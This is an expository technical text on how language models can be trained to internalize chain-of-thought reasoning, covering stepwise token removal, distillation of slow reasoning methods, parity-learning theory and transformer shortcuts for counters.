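The 2024 method, stepwise internalization, needs no teacher or emulator. Deng and colleagues first train a model to write the full chain of thought. They then keep training it while removing tokens from the start of the chain, a few at a time.

Let x be the question, z₁, …, zₘ the reasoning tokens and y the answer. Training starts by minimizing

−log P(y, z₁, …, zₘ | x),

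which makes the reasoning and answer as probable as possible given the question. After t training steps, the method drops the first s(t) reasoning tokens and minimizes

−log P(y, z₍ₛ₍ₜ₎₊₁₎, …, zₘ | x).

By step t, training has removed s(t) = ⌊Δt/E⌋ reasoning tokens, where Δ is the number of tokens to remove per pass through the data, E is the number of training steps in a pass, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Once s(t) reaches m, the number of reasoning tokens in the full chain, only the answer remains. For multiplication, Δ is 8. With 808,000 examples in batches of 32, one pass takes 25,250 steps, so training removes a token about every 3,150 steps. The 246 reasoning tokens of a nine-digit product are gone after 31 passes.

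The table shows 12 × 34 at all seven stages. The units digit comes first, so 48 appears as 8 4, 360 as 0 6 3, and 408 as 8 0 4.

| Stage | Reasoning the model still writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | None | 8 0 4 |

At stage 1, the model has to write the 4 in 48 without first writing the 8. By stage 3, it no longer writes any of 48 but still needs that value, or some equivalent, to turn 360 into 408. Each stage adds only one token's worth of hidden work.

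Even so, changing the target at each stage can derail training, so Deng and colleagues added two safeguards. One is to reset the optimizer, the program that sets how far each weight moves, every time a token is removed. The optimizer relies partly on a running average of the squares of recent gradients, which measure how strongly the error responds to each weight. Removing a token changes the error abruptly and makes these averages misleading.

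The other safeguard is removal smoothing. Without it, a model that has adapted perfectly to s missing tokens would have had no practice with s + 1. The method therefore removes s(t) + o tokens, where o is a random whole number with probability proportional to e^(−4o). About 98% of the time o is 0, and otherwise the model practices with one or more extra tokens missing.

Both safeguards mattered on seven-digit multiplication. Accuracy collapsed after about 50 removed tokens without removal smoothing and did not recover, and it collapsed after about 100 without the optimizer reset. Even with both safeguards, accuracy briefly fell to zero during training but recovered. Training failed when the schedule removed 16 tokens per pass instead of 8. Deleting the chain from the end worked much worse than deleting it from the beginning. Deng and colleagues suspect the last steps are harder to internalize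 because they depend on all the earlier ones, and the model has few positions left in which to compute them.

The outcome could also depend on the random seed. In one comparison on nine-digit multiplication, two runs differed only in their seed. One solved the task after the whole chain of thought had been removed, and the other failed.

### Nine digits, then eleven

The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, on products of two numbers with the same number of digits.

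| Training | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Copied hidden states (2023) | 97% | 10% | – | – |
| Stepwise internalization (2024) | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Written steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On nine-digit multiplication, the internalized model was 11 times as fast as the one that wrote out its steps. GPT-4, given five examples in its prompt, got none of the nine-digit products right even when it wrote out its reasoning. According to *Internalize CoT Step by Step*, the page for the published code, the experiments trained a separate model for each number of digits, so differences between training runs may explain why the five-digit model did slightly worse than the nine-digit one. None of these scores tests a model on longer numbers than it was trained on.

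When multiplying two 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small could no longer drop every written step. When it dropped only some of them, its accuracy stayed above 70% and it ran four times as fast as with the full written chain. The same network may still be able to hold the whole procedure in its weights. Deng and colleagues cite a project in which other researchers trained GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits without written steps, using a method specific to arithmetic that mixes short and long problems. If its 12 layers are enough for that, the failure at 11 digits probably came from training.

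In the nine-digit result, the model uses a separate forward pass for each digit of the answer. For an 18-digit product, the longest path to the last digit therefore runs through 18 × 12 = 216 layers. With 246 reasoning tokens before the answer, the path would be 264 × 12 = 3,168 layers. Internalization removes most of this serial computation but leaves far more than the 12 layers of a single forward pass.

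The model can also store intermediate results at the positions of the answer digits. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a two-layer transformer that had learned four-digit multiplication by stepwise internalization, with 100% accuracy. The first layer combines pairs of digits and stores the results at different positions, including those of answer digits already generated. The second layer collects the results it needs for the next digit. On the simpler tasks of Tsilivis and colleagues, internalization sometimes succeeded with just one layer.

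### Word problems

The GSM8K word problems come closer to testing a single pass because most of their answers are one token long. The written chains are short, with a median of 24 tokens in the test set, because Deng and colleagues kept only the equations. They fine-tuned all four models in the table on about 378,000 problems. The last column shows how much of the gap between direct answers and written steps the method closed.

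| Model | Direct answer | Internalized | Written steps | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% | 67% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% | 43% |

Internalized Mistral scored 13 points higher than a Mistral model trained on the same problems without the steps. It also beat GPT-4, which scored 44% when it answered directly, but that comparison is less useful because GPT-4 was given only five examples, while Mistral had trained on hundreds of thousands of similar problems.

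Phi-3 is the exception. It did best with written steps, but internalization gained it only three points of a possible 46, so strong written reasoning did not ensure successful internalization. This may have been an unlucky run, since the training is unstable, or Phi-3's written chains may have performed more computation than its layers could take over.

### Learning only from the final answers of a slow method

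A simpler approach lets the model reason at length, discards the reasoning, and trains the same model to give the final answer immediately. Yu, Xu and colleagues tested this at Meta with Llama-2-70B-chat in *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024). In psychology, System 1 is quick, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking. They call any procedure that writes intermediate text before the reply a System 2 method, even if it takes several separate prompts.

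They assumed that nobody had supplied correct answers, so they needed another way to weed out bad ones. They used two kinds of consistency check:

- Run the slow method several times on the same question and keep the majority answer. If there is no majority, drop the question.
- Change the question in a way that should not affect the answer, such as swapping the order of the options. If the answer changes, drop the question.

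Yu and colleagues tried four slow methods. Rephrase and Respond rewrites the question more clearly, then answers it. System 2 Attention rewrites the prompt to remove irrelevant or misleading content, such as a user's opinion about the right answer. They used Branch-Solve-Merge to judge which of two replies is better. It lists several criteria, scores the replies on each one separately, and averages the scores. The fourth was ordinary chain of thought.

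In the table, the figures for judging replies show how often the model agreed with human judges, and the others show accuracy. The last column gives the average number of tokens generated.

| Slow method | Task | Direct | Slow | Distilled | Tokens, slow → distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond | Joining the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 → 26 |
| Rephrase and Respond | Tracking coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 → 50 |
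| System 2 Attention | Trivia with a misleading hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 → 56 |
| Branch-Solve-Merge | Judging replies | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 → 4 |
| Chain of thought | GSM8K | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 → 18 |

After training on at most 200 questions, the last-letter model far outperformed the method it had learned from. The consistency check accounts for some of the improvement, because accuracy was 87.5% without it. Training on the task itself also helped, since the model reached 69.5% when Yu and colleagues trained it on its own direct answers with the same check.

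The strongest result came from the judge, which replaced more than 2,000 tokens with a four-token verdict. Swapping the order of the two replies changed Llama's verdict on 56.7% of pairs before training and 12.2% afterwards. We would expect this drop, since the training data excluded all pairs where the order had changed the verdict. The judge also improved on a second set of conversations unlike its training data. In the other successful tasks, the distilled replies were still 26 to 56 tokens long, so they were not one-pass answers.

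Distillation achieved nothing for mathematics. Yu and colleagues say that these problems need a very different kind of reasoning, and they leave open exactly when distillation works. One plausible difference is how much the steps depend on one another. Branch-Solve-Merge scores its criteria independently, so a network could score them in parallel, whereas each calculation in a word problem may need the result of the previous one.

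The training data was also poor, with only 7,461 questions and answers, and only 56.81% of the answers were right. Wrong answers alone can hardly explain a score of 7%, but the small number of examples may have mattered a great deal. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, reached 38% when trained on about 378,000 questions and answers alone, and 51% when training also included the steps. Meta's result is therefore weak evidence about what a 70-billion-parameter model can compute directly. It mainly shows that training on a few thousand final answers doesn't teach the model to answer without writing out the steps.

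### Hiding the reasoning from the student

These experiments predate models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning. In *Masked Self-Distillation*, Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026) tried to shorten the reasoning of two such models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The teacher and student are copies of the same model, with thinking on for the teacher and off for the student.

The teacher first solves a problem, and Kalwar and colleagues keep its reasoning only if the answer is right. They then show the teacher the question and the first part of this reasoning, while the student sees only the question. The student writes a reply. At every token of the reply, training compares the probabilities q that the student gives to possible next tokens with the teacher's probabilities p, and adjusts the student to reduce

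Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)),

where the sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, that token adds 0.5 × log 10 ≈ 1.15 to the sum. The student thus learns to avoid whatever the teacher finds unlikely. Since the teacher continues from a point partway through the reasoning, the student has to write as if it had already done the earlier part.

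The hidden share of the reasoning can range from none to all, and when all of it is hidden, the student should go straight to the solution. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-4B, with the average number of tokens in brackets. One set of models was trained on GSM8K and another on graph colouring, which means colouring ten vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. The training graphs have 18 edges and need three or four colours, while the harder graphs have 30 edges and need six.

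| Reasoning hidden from the student | GSM8K | Graph colouring | Harder graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (thinking on) | 94.2% (2,332) | 91.9% (6,185) | 45.4% (15,489) |
| Student before training | 86.1% (258) | 29.2% (1,576) | 13.7% (1,254) |
| 0% | 93.5% (1,061) | 92.3% (6,369) | 46.7% (12,439) |
| 30% | 92.7% (1,961) | 95.8% (4,112) | 71.1% (9,384) |
| 50% | 92.8% (1,536) | 97.0% (3,772) | 75.5% (7,986) |
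| 70% | 92.9% (1,124) | 97.5% (3,274) | 79.5% (6,906) |
| 100% | 91.4% (302) | 11.5% (67) | 10.5% (66) |

On GSM8K, the fully masked student scored within three points of the teacher using about an eighth of the tokens. But its 302 tokens are a worked solution, and a direct answer to one of these problems takes about two. Before training, the student could already solve 86% of the problems in 258 tokens. So training removed the separate block of thinking with little loss of accuracy, but the model still reasoned in its visible reply.

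That was not enough for harder mathematics. On AIME 2025 competition problems, the fully masked student got 17.8% right, compared with 18.9% before training and 61.1% for the teacher. Hiding 30% of the reasoning preserved most of the accuracy, at 54.4%, but cut the length only from about 18,200 tokens to 14,700.

On graph colouring, students with 30–70% of the reasoning hidden outperformed the teacher and wrote a third to a half fewer tokens. On the harder graphs, the best of them beat the teacher by 34 points. Training on graphs does not explain this lead by itself, because a student trained on graphs with no reasoning hidden scored about the same as the teacher. Kalwar and colleagues noticed that when students had part of the reasoning hidden, their written reasoning seems to start in the middle, which fits the idea that they do the first part internally.

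But a shorter chain does not prove that computation has moved into the weights, because the model may have stopped writing text it never needed. On GSM8K, the student with nothing hidden wrote slightly fewer tokens than the one with 70% hidden, and was slightly more accurate. Its teacher had no extra reasoning to pass on, so something other than internalizing a hidden part of the chain must have cut its tokens by more than half. Kalwar and colleagues think this kind of training makes a student settle on one of the teacher's likely ways of replying, which can happen to be short.

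When all the reasoning was hidden, graph colouring collapsed to 11.5%, and Kalwar and colleagues concluded that full internalization is not feasible for this task. One of their own comparisons points the other way. They also trained a student by plain imitation, on the teacher's solutions without any reasoning, and it coloured 88.7% of the familiar graphs correctly in 68 tokens. The weights for a direct answer therefore exist, at least for graphs of this size, and training can find them. (As in multiplication, the model writes the colours one after another and can read the earlier ones.)

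The imitating student did not generalize. It scored 11.4% on the harder graphs and 0% on GSM8K, where it kept writing until it hit the limit of 32,000 tokens. The fully masked student still scored 87% on GSM8K. The two students trained for very different lengths of time, 30,000 steps for imitation and 200 for masked self-distillation, although Kalwar and colleagues report that the masked models had converged.

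### Shortening the chain instead of removing it

Other methods also shorten the reasoning rather than remove it. In *CRISP* (2026), the teacher is the model itself with an instruction to be concise, and the student learns to be concise without the instruction. Training regularly replaces the teacher with the latest student, so the target reasoning keeps getting shorter. On hard problems, even the concise teacher reasons at length, so training does little to shorten the student's reasoning. *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) has a larger model rewrite the student's reasoning and keep only the necessary steps. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) replaces the written chain with a short series of invented tokens, which the model still produces one at a time.

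*Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a model internalized the reasoning it was trained on, or some computation learned from it. The researchers trained a model on synthetic reasoning about long documents, then scaled down the resulting weight changes and added them to the original model. At half strength, the model wrote out its reasoning and averaged 1,637 tokens per reply. At quarter strength, the version said to have internalized the reasoning, it averaged 132. The original model averaged 61 tokens on the same test, so some of the benefit at quarter strength may come from replies that were about twice as long.

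## Why does removing steps gradually work where training on answers fails?

GPT-2 Small learned to multiply nine-digit numbers directly when training removed the written steps a few at a time, but not when it trained on answers alone. The network was the same in both cases, so suitable weights existed, but training on answers alone failed to find them. Theorists trying to explain why have mostly studied parity, which is simple enough to calculate exactly how much signal training receives.

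In the earlier parity example, the label depended on every input bit. In this harder version, the input has d random bits, and the label is the parity of an unknown subset of k of them. A single hidden layer can compute this parity once the subset is known, so the difficulty lies in finding the subset.

### No credit for eleven out of twelve

Suppose the label is the parity of 12 of the 25 input bits, and a network has found 11 of them. Its answer is wrong whenever the missing bit is a one, which happens half the time, so it does no better than a network that has found none. The parity of any wrong set of bits matches the label exactly half the time, so accuracy stays at 50% until the network has the right set.

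Most tasks are easier to learn from answers alone. If the label were a majority vote of 11 hidden bits, each bit by itself would match the label 62% of the time, so training could identify the bits one by one.

The gradient contains almost no information either. There are 5,200,300 ways to choose 12 bits out of 25, and the parities of different sets are uncorrelated. If a network's outputs lie between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all these parities add up to at most 1. Its typical correlation with a randomly chosen parity is therefore at most 1/√5,200,300, or about 1 in 2,280. For 50 bits out of 100, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, so even tiny errors in the gradient can hide the signal.

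Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, extend earlier proofs of this kind to training on a finite set of examples. They show that if k grows in proportion to d, a method that learns from averaged gradients needs more than polynomially many gradients to do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that an adversary chooses very small errors in the gradients, which is a harsher condition than ordinary rounding.

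The examples contain enough information to identify the unknown set of bits. Each one gives an equation modulo 2 for that set, and Gaussian elimination can solve these equations with about d examples and d³ steps. Kim and Suzuki explain that elimination can compare individual examples, while the training they analyze uses only the gradient averaged over all of them. They also cite a proof that stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can in principle learn parity in polynomial time, so the obstacle is specific to learning from averaged gradients.

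### Pairs are easy to find

Written steps remove this obstacle by breaking the parity into small parts. If the parity depends on eight bits, the model can write the parity of each of four pairs, combine those four results into two, and then combine the two into one. Each of these seven steps depends on only two earlier tokens. Kim and Suzuki proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn all the steps in a single weight update if training supplies the correct earlier steps.

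The steps also reveal much of the secret, because whoever writes them must already know which bits count. The method therefore teaches the model a known procedure rather than having it discover one.

*Chain Of Thought Compression* (Li, Li et al., 2026) calculates how quickly the signal weakens when a model has to skip steps. In the paper, a result has an order-r interaction with r inputs if it depends on all of them together but is independent of any smaller group of them. The parity of two bits has order 2, and the parity of four has order 4.

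If we write the bits as 1 and −1, parity is a product. At the start of training, attention gives all m tokens in the context equal weight, so each contributes 1/m to the average. The product of r particular tokens then has a weight of about 1/mʳ, and the gradient that points to those tokens has about the same size. With n training examples, random noise in the gradient is about 1/(m√n). The signal exceeds the noise when

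1/mʳ > 1/(m√n), or n > m^(2(r−1)).

The table gives the results for a context of 100 tokens, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

| Inputs to combine | Size of the signal | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁸ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 10¹² |

Skipping one level of the tree, so that a step combines four bits instead of two, multiplies the data needed by 100 million. This figure is based on estimates of how much data makes the signal visible. The calculation uses an upper limit on the noise, so it does not prove that training must fail with fewer examples.

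### From the Louvre to Europe

Skipping steps raises the order only in some problems. When a model gets from the Louvre to Europe through Paris and France, each step depends only on the one before, so the final answer depends only on the Louvre. Li and colleagues call such problems reducible. In an irreducible problem, such as a long calculation, each step combines several earlier results, so a model must combine more inputs at once the more steps it skips.

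To see which kind of problem common tests contain, they measured how strongly groups of words in a question predicted its answer, and whether a larger group predicted it better than any of its subgroups. In StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, larger groups added little. In GSM8K, a set of math word problems, they added more, which suggests that these problems are less reducible. But the method measures only which words occur together, so it is a rough guide to the reasoning a problem requires.

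Chains of lookups are not always reducible in this sense. In Yao and colleagues' questions about invented people, the answer depended on the person and every relation in the chain, so each extra step added an input. This fits their finding that longer chains needed far more training data unless some relations were fixed.

Some methods replace the written steps with extra tokens whose vectors are unconstrained. Li and colleagues argue that these tokens do not help if training never specifies what they should hold. If the vectors are the same for every input, they cannot carry intermediate results. If the model computes them from the input, as in Coconut, they could carry such results, but training provides only a weak and noisy signal for learning the right ones.

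They tested this on parity with 16 bits. As they replaced more of the written steps with fixed vectors, the training needed to reach 100% accuracy rose to 314,000 updates. When they also trained a small classifier to recover the missing steps at those positions, training never took more than 33,400 updates. The classifier gives the model intermediate targets again, although the steps no longer appear in the text.

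The same idea helped on logic puzzles written as short stories, where each answer requires 3 to 10 steps of AND, OR, XOR and NOT. For text, the vectors at the extra tokens were trained to resemble the model's own vectors for the written steps. With all the steps replaced, this raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy from 77.9% to 95.0%, compared with 100% for written reasoning.

### One missing bit at a time

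Two proofs from 2026 show how gradual removal can avoid the weak signal without such targets. In the first, by Tsilivis and colleagues, the written chain consists of running parities. z₁ is the first hidden bit, z₂ is the parity of the first two hidden bits, and so on up to z_k, the answer.

1. Training begins with the full chain. The model learns to write z₁ straight after the input, and then to get each further parity from the previous one and one more bit.
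2. Training deletes z₁, so the model now has to write z₂ straight after the input. At that position its weights still pick out only the first hidden bit, so it is wrong exactly when the second hidden bit is a one.
3. These errors identify the second bit. Once the model has learned to include it, training deletes z₂, and the third bit becomes the missing one.

If two bits were missing, the model would be wrong when exactly one of them was a one, so neither bit alone would predict an error. This is why it matters that the method deletes one step at a time. A network trained only on answers would get the same clear signal if it had found all but one of the bits, but it has no way to get that far.

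The theorem guarantees that training succeeds with high probability in k phases. Each phase takes a number of updates proportional to d and a number of examples that grows roughly as d³. The final model gives the correct parity for each of the 2ᵈ inputs in a single forward pass, so it meets the strict definition of internalization.

The model is much simpler than a real transformer. It has one attention layer, whose weights depend only on the positions of the tokens, and it leaves out the usual softmax. After attention, it computes

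σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d),

where σ is a fixed zigzag that equals 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones. A weight of 1 on each hidden bit and 0 on the others gives the right answer. The network thus has the parity operation built in and only needs to learn which bits to include. Tsilivis and colleagues also round the weights to whole numbers after each phase, although their experiments worked without this.

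They think the fixed zigzag is the main reason the theorem guarantees correct answers on all inputs, while the ordinary transformers they trained on counters did worse on unfamiliar ones. Those transformers also had to learn the operation itself and could learn a version that worked only on typical inputs.

### Half the remaining steps at a time

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that training can also remove many steps at once. Each stage after the first hides the lowest remaining level of the tree of pairs. With 16 hidden bits, the tree has 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 steps. The first stage shows them all, the second hides eight, the third hides four more, and the fourth hides two more, leaving only the answer. That makes log₂ 16 = 4 stages, compared with 15 for removing one step at a time.

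Each stage trains one layer. The first layer learns to compute the parities of the eight pairs while the chain is still visible. When training hides those results, the first layer keeps computing them, and the second layer learns to combine them in pairs. Each layer therefore has to find only two inputs for each result. In the proof, each stage needs slightly more than n² examples for an input of n bits, close to the m² that Li and colleagues estimated for pairs.

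To test this, Huang and colleagues trained a four-layer model on 30-bit inputs in which only 16 of the bits affected the answer. There are about 145 million ways to choose 16 bits from 30. The error jumped each time they hid a level of the tree during training, then quickly fell back to almost zero. After 2,000 updates, the model was 100% accurate on new inputs with none of the steps visible. In each layer, attention focused on exactly the two inputs needed for each result.

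This model, too, has much of the solution built in:

- Training changes only the attention weights. A fixed function turns the average of two bits into their parity.
- Fixed gates assign each layer to one level of the tree, and a special mask lets each position see only lower levels.
- The method rounds the attention weights to whole numbers after every update, which stops later stages from changing layers that have already learned their task.
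- Zeros take the place of the hidden steps, so the model still has k − 1 extra positions in which to compute. It answers in one forward pass, but with added width.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that language models would need some rule for dividing a chain of thought into stages, because ordinary reasoning has no clear levels.

### Short gaps and long ones

These proofs are compatible with the finding that the signal fades as a model skips more steps, because the cases differ in whether the hidden results are still available inside the network. In the case Li and colleagues describe, the tokens that replace the lowest level of the tree do not hold its results, so the next level has to combine four input bits directly. In the two proofs, the network can already compute the results removed from the chain. The model that learns one bit at a time has the earlier bits in its weights, and the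 layered model has the earlier results in its vectors, so each stage leaves only one bit or one pair to find.

How many inputs each removed result combines matters more than how many tokens are removed at once. Removing eight parities together is safe if the first layer already computes all eight. But in Deng and colleagues' multiplication experiments, training failed when the schedule removed tokens too quickly, possibly because the model had not yet learned to do without the tokens already removed. This part of the explanation is a guess, since neither proof covers ordinary transformers or multiplication.

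### The middle digits

Bai and colleagues looked for a similar difficulty in multiplication by comparing two small transformers with the same design. The two-layer model described earlier learned four-digit multiplication by stepwise internalization. The other trained on the same 80,800 problems without the steps and got only about 1% of the products right, even after many more passes through the data. A 12-layer model trained the same way did no better. GPT-2 Small had reached 29% when trained on answers alone, but it had already been trained on ordinary text and saw ten times as many problems.

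The failed model still got about 81% of individual digits right. It quickly learned the first digit and the last two, and later the third from the end, but never the four in between. The last digit depends on a single product, and the first probably depends mostly on the leading digits of the two factors, while the middle digits combine many products.

Multiplication from right to left uses a running sum at each position. It consists of all the products of digits that belong there, plus the carry from the position before. The last digit of the sum goes into the answer, and the rest is carried. For 12 × 34:

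- units: 2 × 4 = 8, so write 8;
- tens: 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so write 0 and carry 1;
- hundreds: 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so write 4.

When multiplying two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the end of the answer depends on ten digit products, including those that affect it only through carries. Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured how much the model's prediction for each answer digit changed. In the failed model, some input digits that should have affected the middle of the answer did not. The researchers could also read the running sums much more accurately from the internalized model's vectors than from the failed model's.

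The internalized model stores products at earlier positions and retrieves them later. The third digit from the end depends on three products for that position and three that affect the carry. The model gathers the relevant pairs of digits while reading the second number and writing the first digit of the answer.

In the successful model's last layer, the vectors for the ten digits form two parallel pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd. This pattern suits arithmetic where only the last digit of a sum matters, because the digits repeat in a cycle. The failed model's vectors have no obvious pattern.

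To check their explanation, Bai and colleagues trained the two-layer model on text containing only questions and answers, but added an objective that made a simple readout from two attention heads predict the running sum at each answer digit. Accuracy rose to 99%. The model could therefore learn to multiply directly without ever seeing a chain of thought, as long as training specified the right intermediate results. This fix works only for multiplication, since someone has to know which intermediate results to specify.

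*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) objects that these distant connections come from writing the digits in a line. If the products of digits are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can multiply by repeating a local operation. The difficulty therefore depends on the format and the architecture, but it remains for a language model that reads its digits in a line and has a fixed number of layers. A network that repeats its steps also still does serial work.

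### All the stages at once

If written steps help because they leave only short gaps, the stages may not have to come in order. Tsilivis and colleagues first tested this with a plain feedforward network on the parity of 12 hidden bits out of 25. They flipped 10% of the labels at random, which makes Gaussian elimination fail. Nobody knows an efficient way to learn such parities from the labels alone.

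The network received the 25 bits along with 11 hints, which were the running parities of the hidden bits. One version of training removed the hints in stages, and another mixed examples from all the stages at random from the start. The network learned to give the parity without hints in both versions, while training that never included hints failed throughout.

They then trained transformers on counters, using a mixture of chains of every length, from no steps to the full chain. Each example indicated how long the answer should be. The models could then answer directly or write the full chain, depending on the length requested. When they wrote the full chain, they also handled unfamiliar inputs better than models trained in stages, which had lost some of that ability as training removed their steps.

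A mixture is simpler to use because it needs no schedule for removing tokens. It is also closer to ordinary text, where some explanations are long and others skip most of the steps. But mixing does not always replace an ordered curriculum. For Yao and colleagues' lookup questions, training on easier questions first worked much better than mixing them in. Those easier questions were separate problems with fewer steps, whereas the mixture here contains the same kind of problem with different amounts of the work written out.

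## Does an internalized procedure run through the layers or across the width?

A network that has internalized a chain of thought gives the answers that the written steps used to give, but it may reach them by another method. Suppose the chain added 25 numbers one at a time. After training removes the chain, the network might still add them in order, with each layer doing one former step, which would take about 25 layers. Deng and colleagues designed their 2023 method around this layer-by-layer approach. Alternatively, the network might add all 25 numbers at once, which takes few layers but more parallel computation. Tsilivis and colleagues tested which kind of solution training produces.

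### Twenty-five updates in four layers

Their main task was a counter, which keeps a running total of inputs from 0 to n − 1 and wraps round at n. A second task used S3, the set of six permutations of three objects. Each input left the objects alone, swapped two of them or shifted all three by one place, and the network had to give the final arrangement. The order of the inputs matters for S3 but not for the counter.

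Each problem had 15, 20 or 25 updates, and the networks in the main experiment had four layers. A counter run used 6.4 million random sequences, far too few to memorize the task: counting modulo 7, for example, has 7²⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10²¹ possible sequences of 25 inputs. Most runs either solved the task or did no better than chance, so Tsilivis and colleagues repeated each one with 30 random seeds and counted a run as successful if its accuracy exceeded 95%.

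Training on written steps succeeded where training on final answers alone failed. Gradually removing the steps often succeeded too, even on S3 and sometimes with a single layer. A network therefore does not need a separate layer for each former step. The one-layer networks for counting modulo 3 were very wide, with 2,048-number vectors and 8,192 hidden units.

On counters modulo 3, 5 and 7, deleting states from the beginning of the chain worked about a third of the time, but deleting them from the end never worked. Deng and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in multiplication. Tsilivis and colleagues think this is because deleting from the beginning keeps the hard calculation right after the input, while deleting from the end moves it to a new position at every stage, so the network has to adapt each time.

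A third schedule worked better than either for the one-layer networks. It steadily widened the gaps between written states, keeping every state at first, then every second one, then every third.

### One sum instead of twenty-five

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) calls a solution with far fewer layers than updates a shortcut. It shows that one layer is enough for parity, because attention can add up all the bits at once.

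Other counters can work the same way. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and adds 25 inputs modulo 7, each at most 6. The inputs sum to at most 150, and the small network has to turn this sum into a remainder between 0 and 6. As the sum grows from 0 to 150, the remainder drops from 6 to 0 twenty-one times. Each drop takes two bends in the function the network computes, so about 43 ReLU units are enough. The network never computes the 24 intermediate states that a written chain would contain.

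A single sum does not work for S3, but two counts do. Start with the objects in the order ABC and apply a left shift, a swap of the first two objects, and another left shift:

ABC → BCA → CBA → BAC.

The swap alone would also have given BAC, because after one swap the second shift cancels the first. A first layer can therefore work out, at each position, whether the number of swaps so far is odd or even. A second layer can then add up the shifts modulo 3, counting a shift as −1 if it comes after an odd number of swaps. (Swapping the last two objects is the same as swapping the first two and then shifting left.)

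Liu and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If a system can be built from counters and simple memory units, a transformer can track it with a number of layers that does not grow with the number of updates. Mathematicians call such systems solvable. Some need very few layers. Two are enough to track a position on a line with a wall at each end, however long the line is.

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, transformers learned shortcuts through ordinary training, without gradual removal of a chain of thought. But their task required the network to give the state after every update, so training provided intermediate targets that Tsilivis and colleagues' answer-only training lacked.

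### Four layers against twenty-five

To compare width with depth, Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks of 4, 10 and 25 layers at each of three sizes, roughly 5, 12 and 20 million parameters. The table shows the three networks at the largest size.

| Layers | Numbers per vector | Hidden units per layer | Attention heads per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 | 4,096 | 128 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,024 | 128 |
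| 25 | 344 | 512 | 86 |

On counters modulo 7, 11 and 13 with 25 updates, extra width improved the chance of success more than extra depth did. The 25-layer networks did poorly, even though they had a layer for every update. Tsilivis and colleagues take this as evidence that internalization spreads the steps across the width of the network.

The evidence is indirect, because success rates measure how often training worked, not what the networks computed. All the networks trained with the same learning rate and number of updates, which may have suited the shallow ones better. The number of attention heads may also have mattered, since in separate tests on counting modulo 2, networks with more heads succeeded more often even when their vectors stayed the same size. The number of heads could help explain why the 25-layer networks in the table did worse, but it can't explain a difference between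 4 layers and 10.

### Why counting modulo 11 is harder than modulo 12

Tsilivis and colleagues also compared counters from modulo 3 to modulo 17. Internalization succeeded less often when the modulus was prime. Counting modulo 11 or 13 was harder than modulo 14, 15 or 16, although the larger counters have more states. Widening the small network in each layer from 256 to 2,048 units helped, but the primes remained harder.

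Their explanation is that some counters split into smaller ones. To work out 7 + 11 + 8 modulo 12, a network can find the remainders modulo 3 and modulo 4 separately:

- modulo 3, the numbers become 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, which leaves 2;
- modulo 4, they become 3 + 3 + 0 = 6, which leaves 2.

The only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases is 2, so the answer is 2. Adding directly gives 26, which is 2 × 12 + 2. By the Chinese remainder theorem, this works whenever the modulus is a product of numbers that share no factor other than 1. It can't be done for 11, because 11 is prime.

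Tsilivis and colleagues used this to construct small transformers for counters. A transformer that handles T updates needs ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉ layers, or five for 25 updates. The number of hidden units per layer depends on the sizes of the smaller counters.

| Modulus | Smaller counters | Hidden units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | None | 50 |
| 12 | 3 and 4 | 36 |
| 13 | None | 58 |
| 14 | 2 and 7 | 44 |
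| 15 | 3 and 5 | 40 |
| 16 | None | 70 |

They conjecture that counters with smaller constructions take fewer examples to learn. Even the narrower of the trained networks had 256 hidden units per layer, far more than any of these constructions uses, so a lack of units is unlikely to be why the primes were harder.

The conjecture does not explain why 16 was easier than 11 and 13, since 16 has the largest construction in the table. One possible reason is that a network can learn to count modulo 16 in stages. Learning whether the total is odd or even rules out half of the answers, and the network can then learn the remainders modulo 4 and modulo 8. A prime modulus has no simpler counter that narrows down the answer. That would resemble the parity problem, where finding some of the hidden bits does not improve the guesses. Nobody has tested whether this is why the primes were harder.

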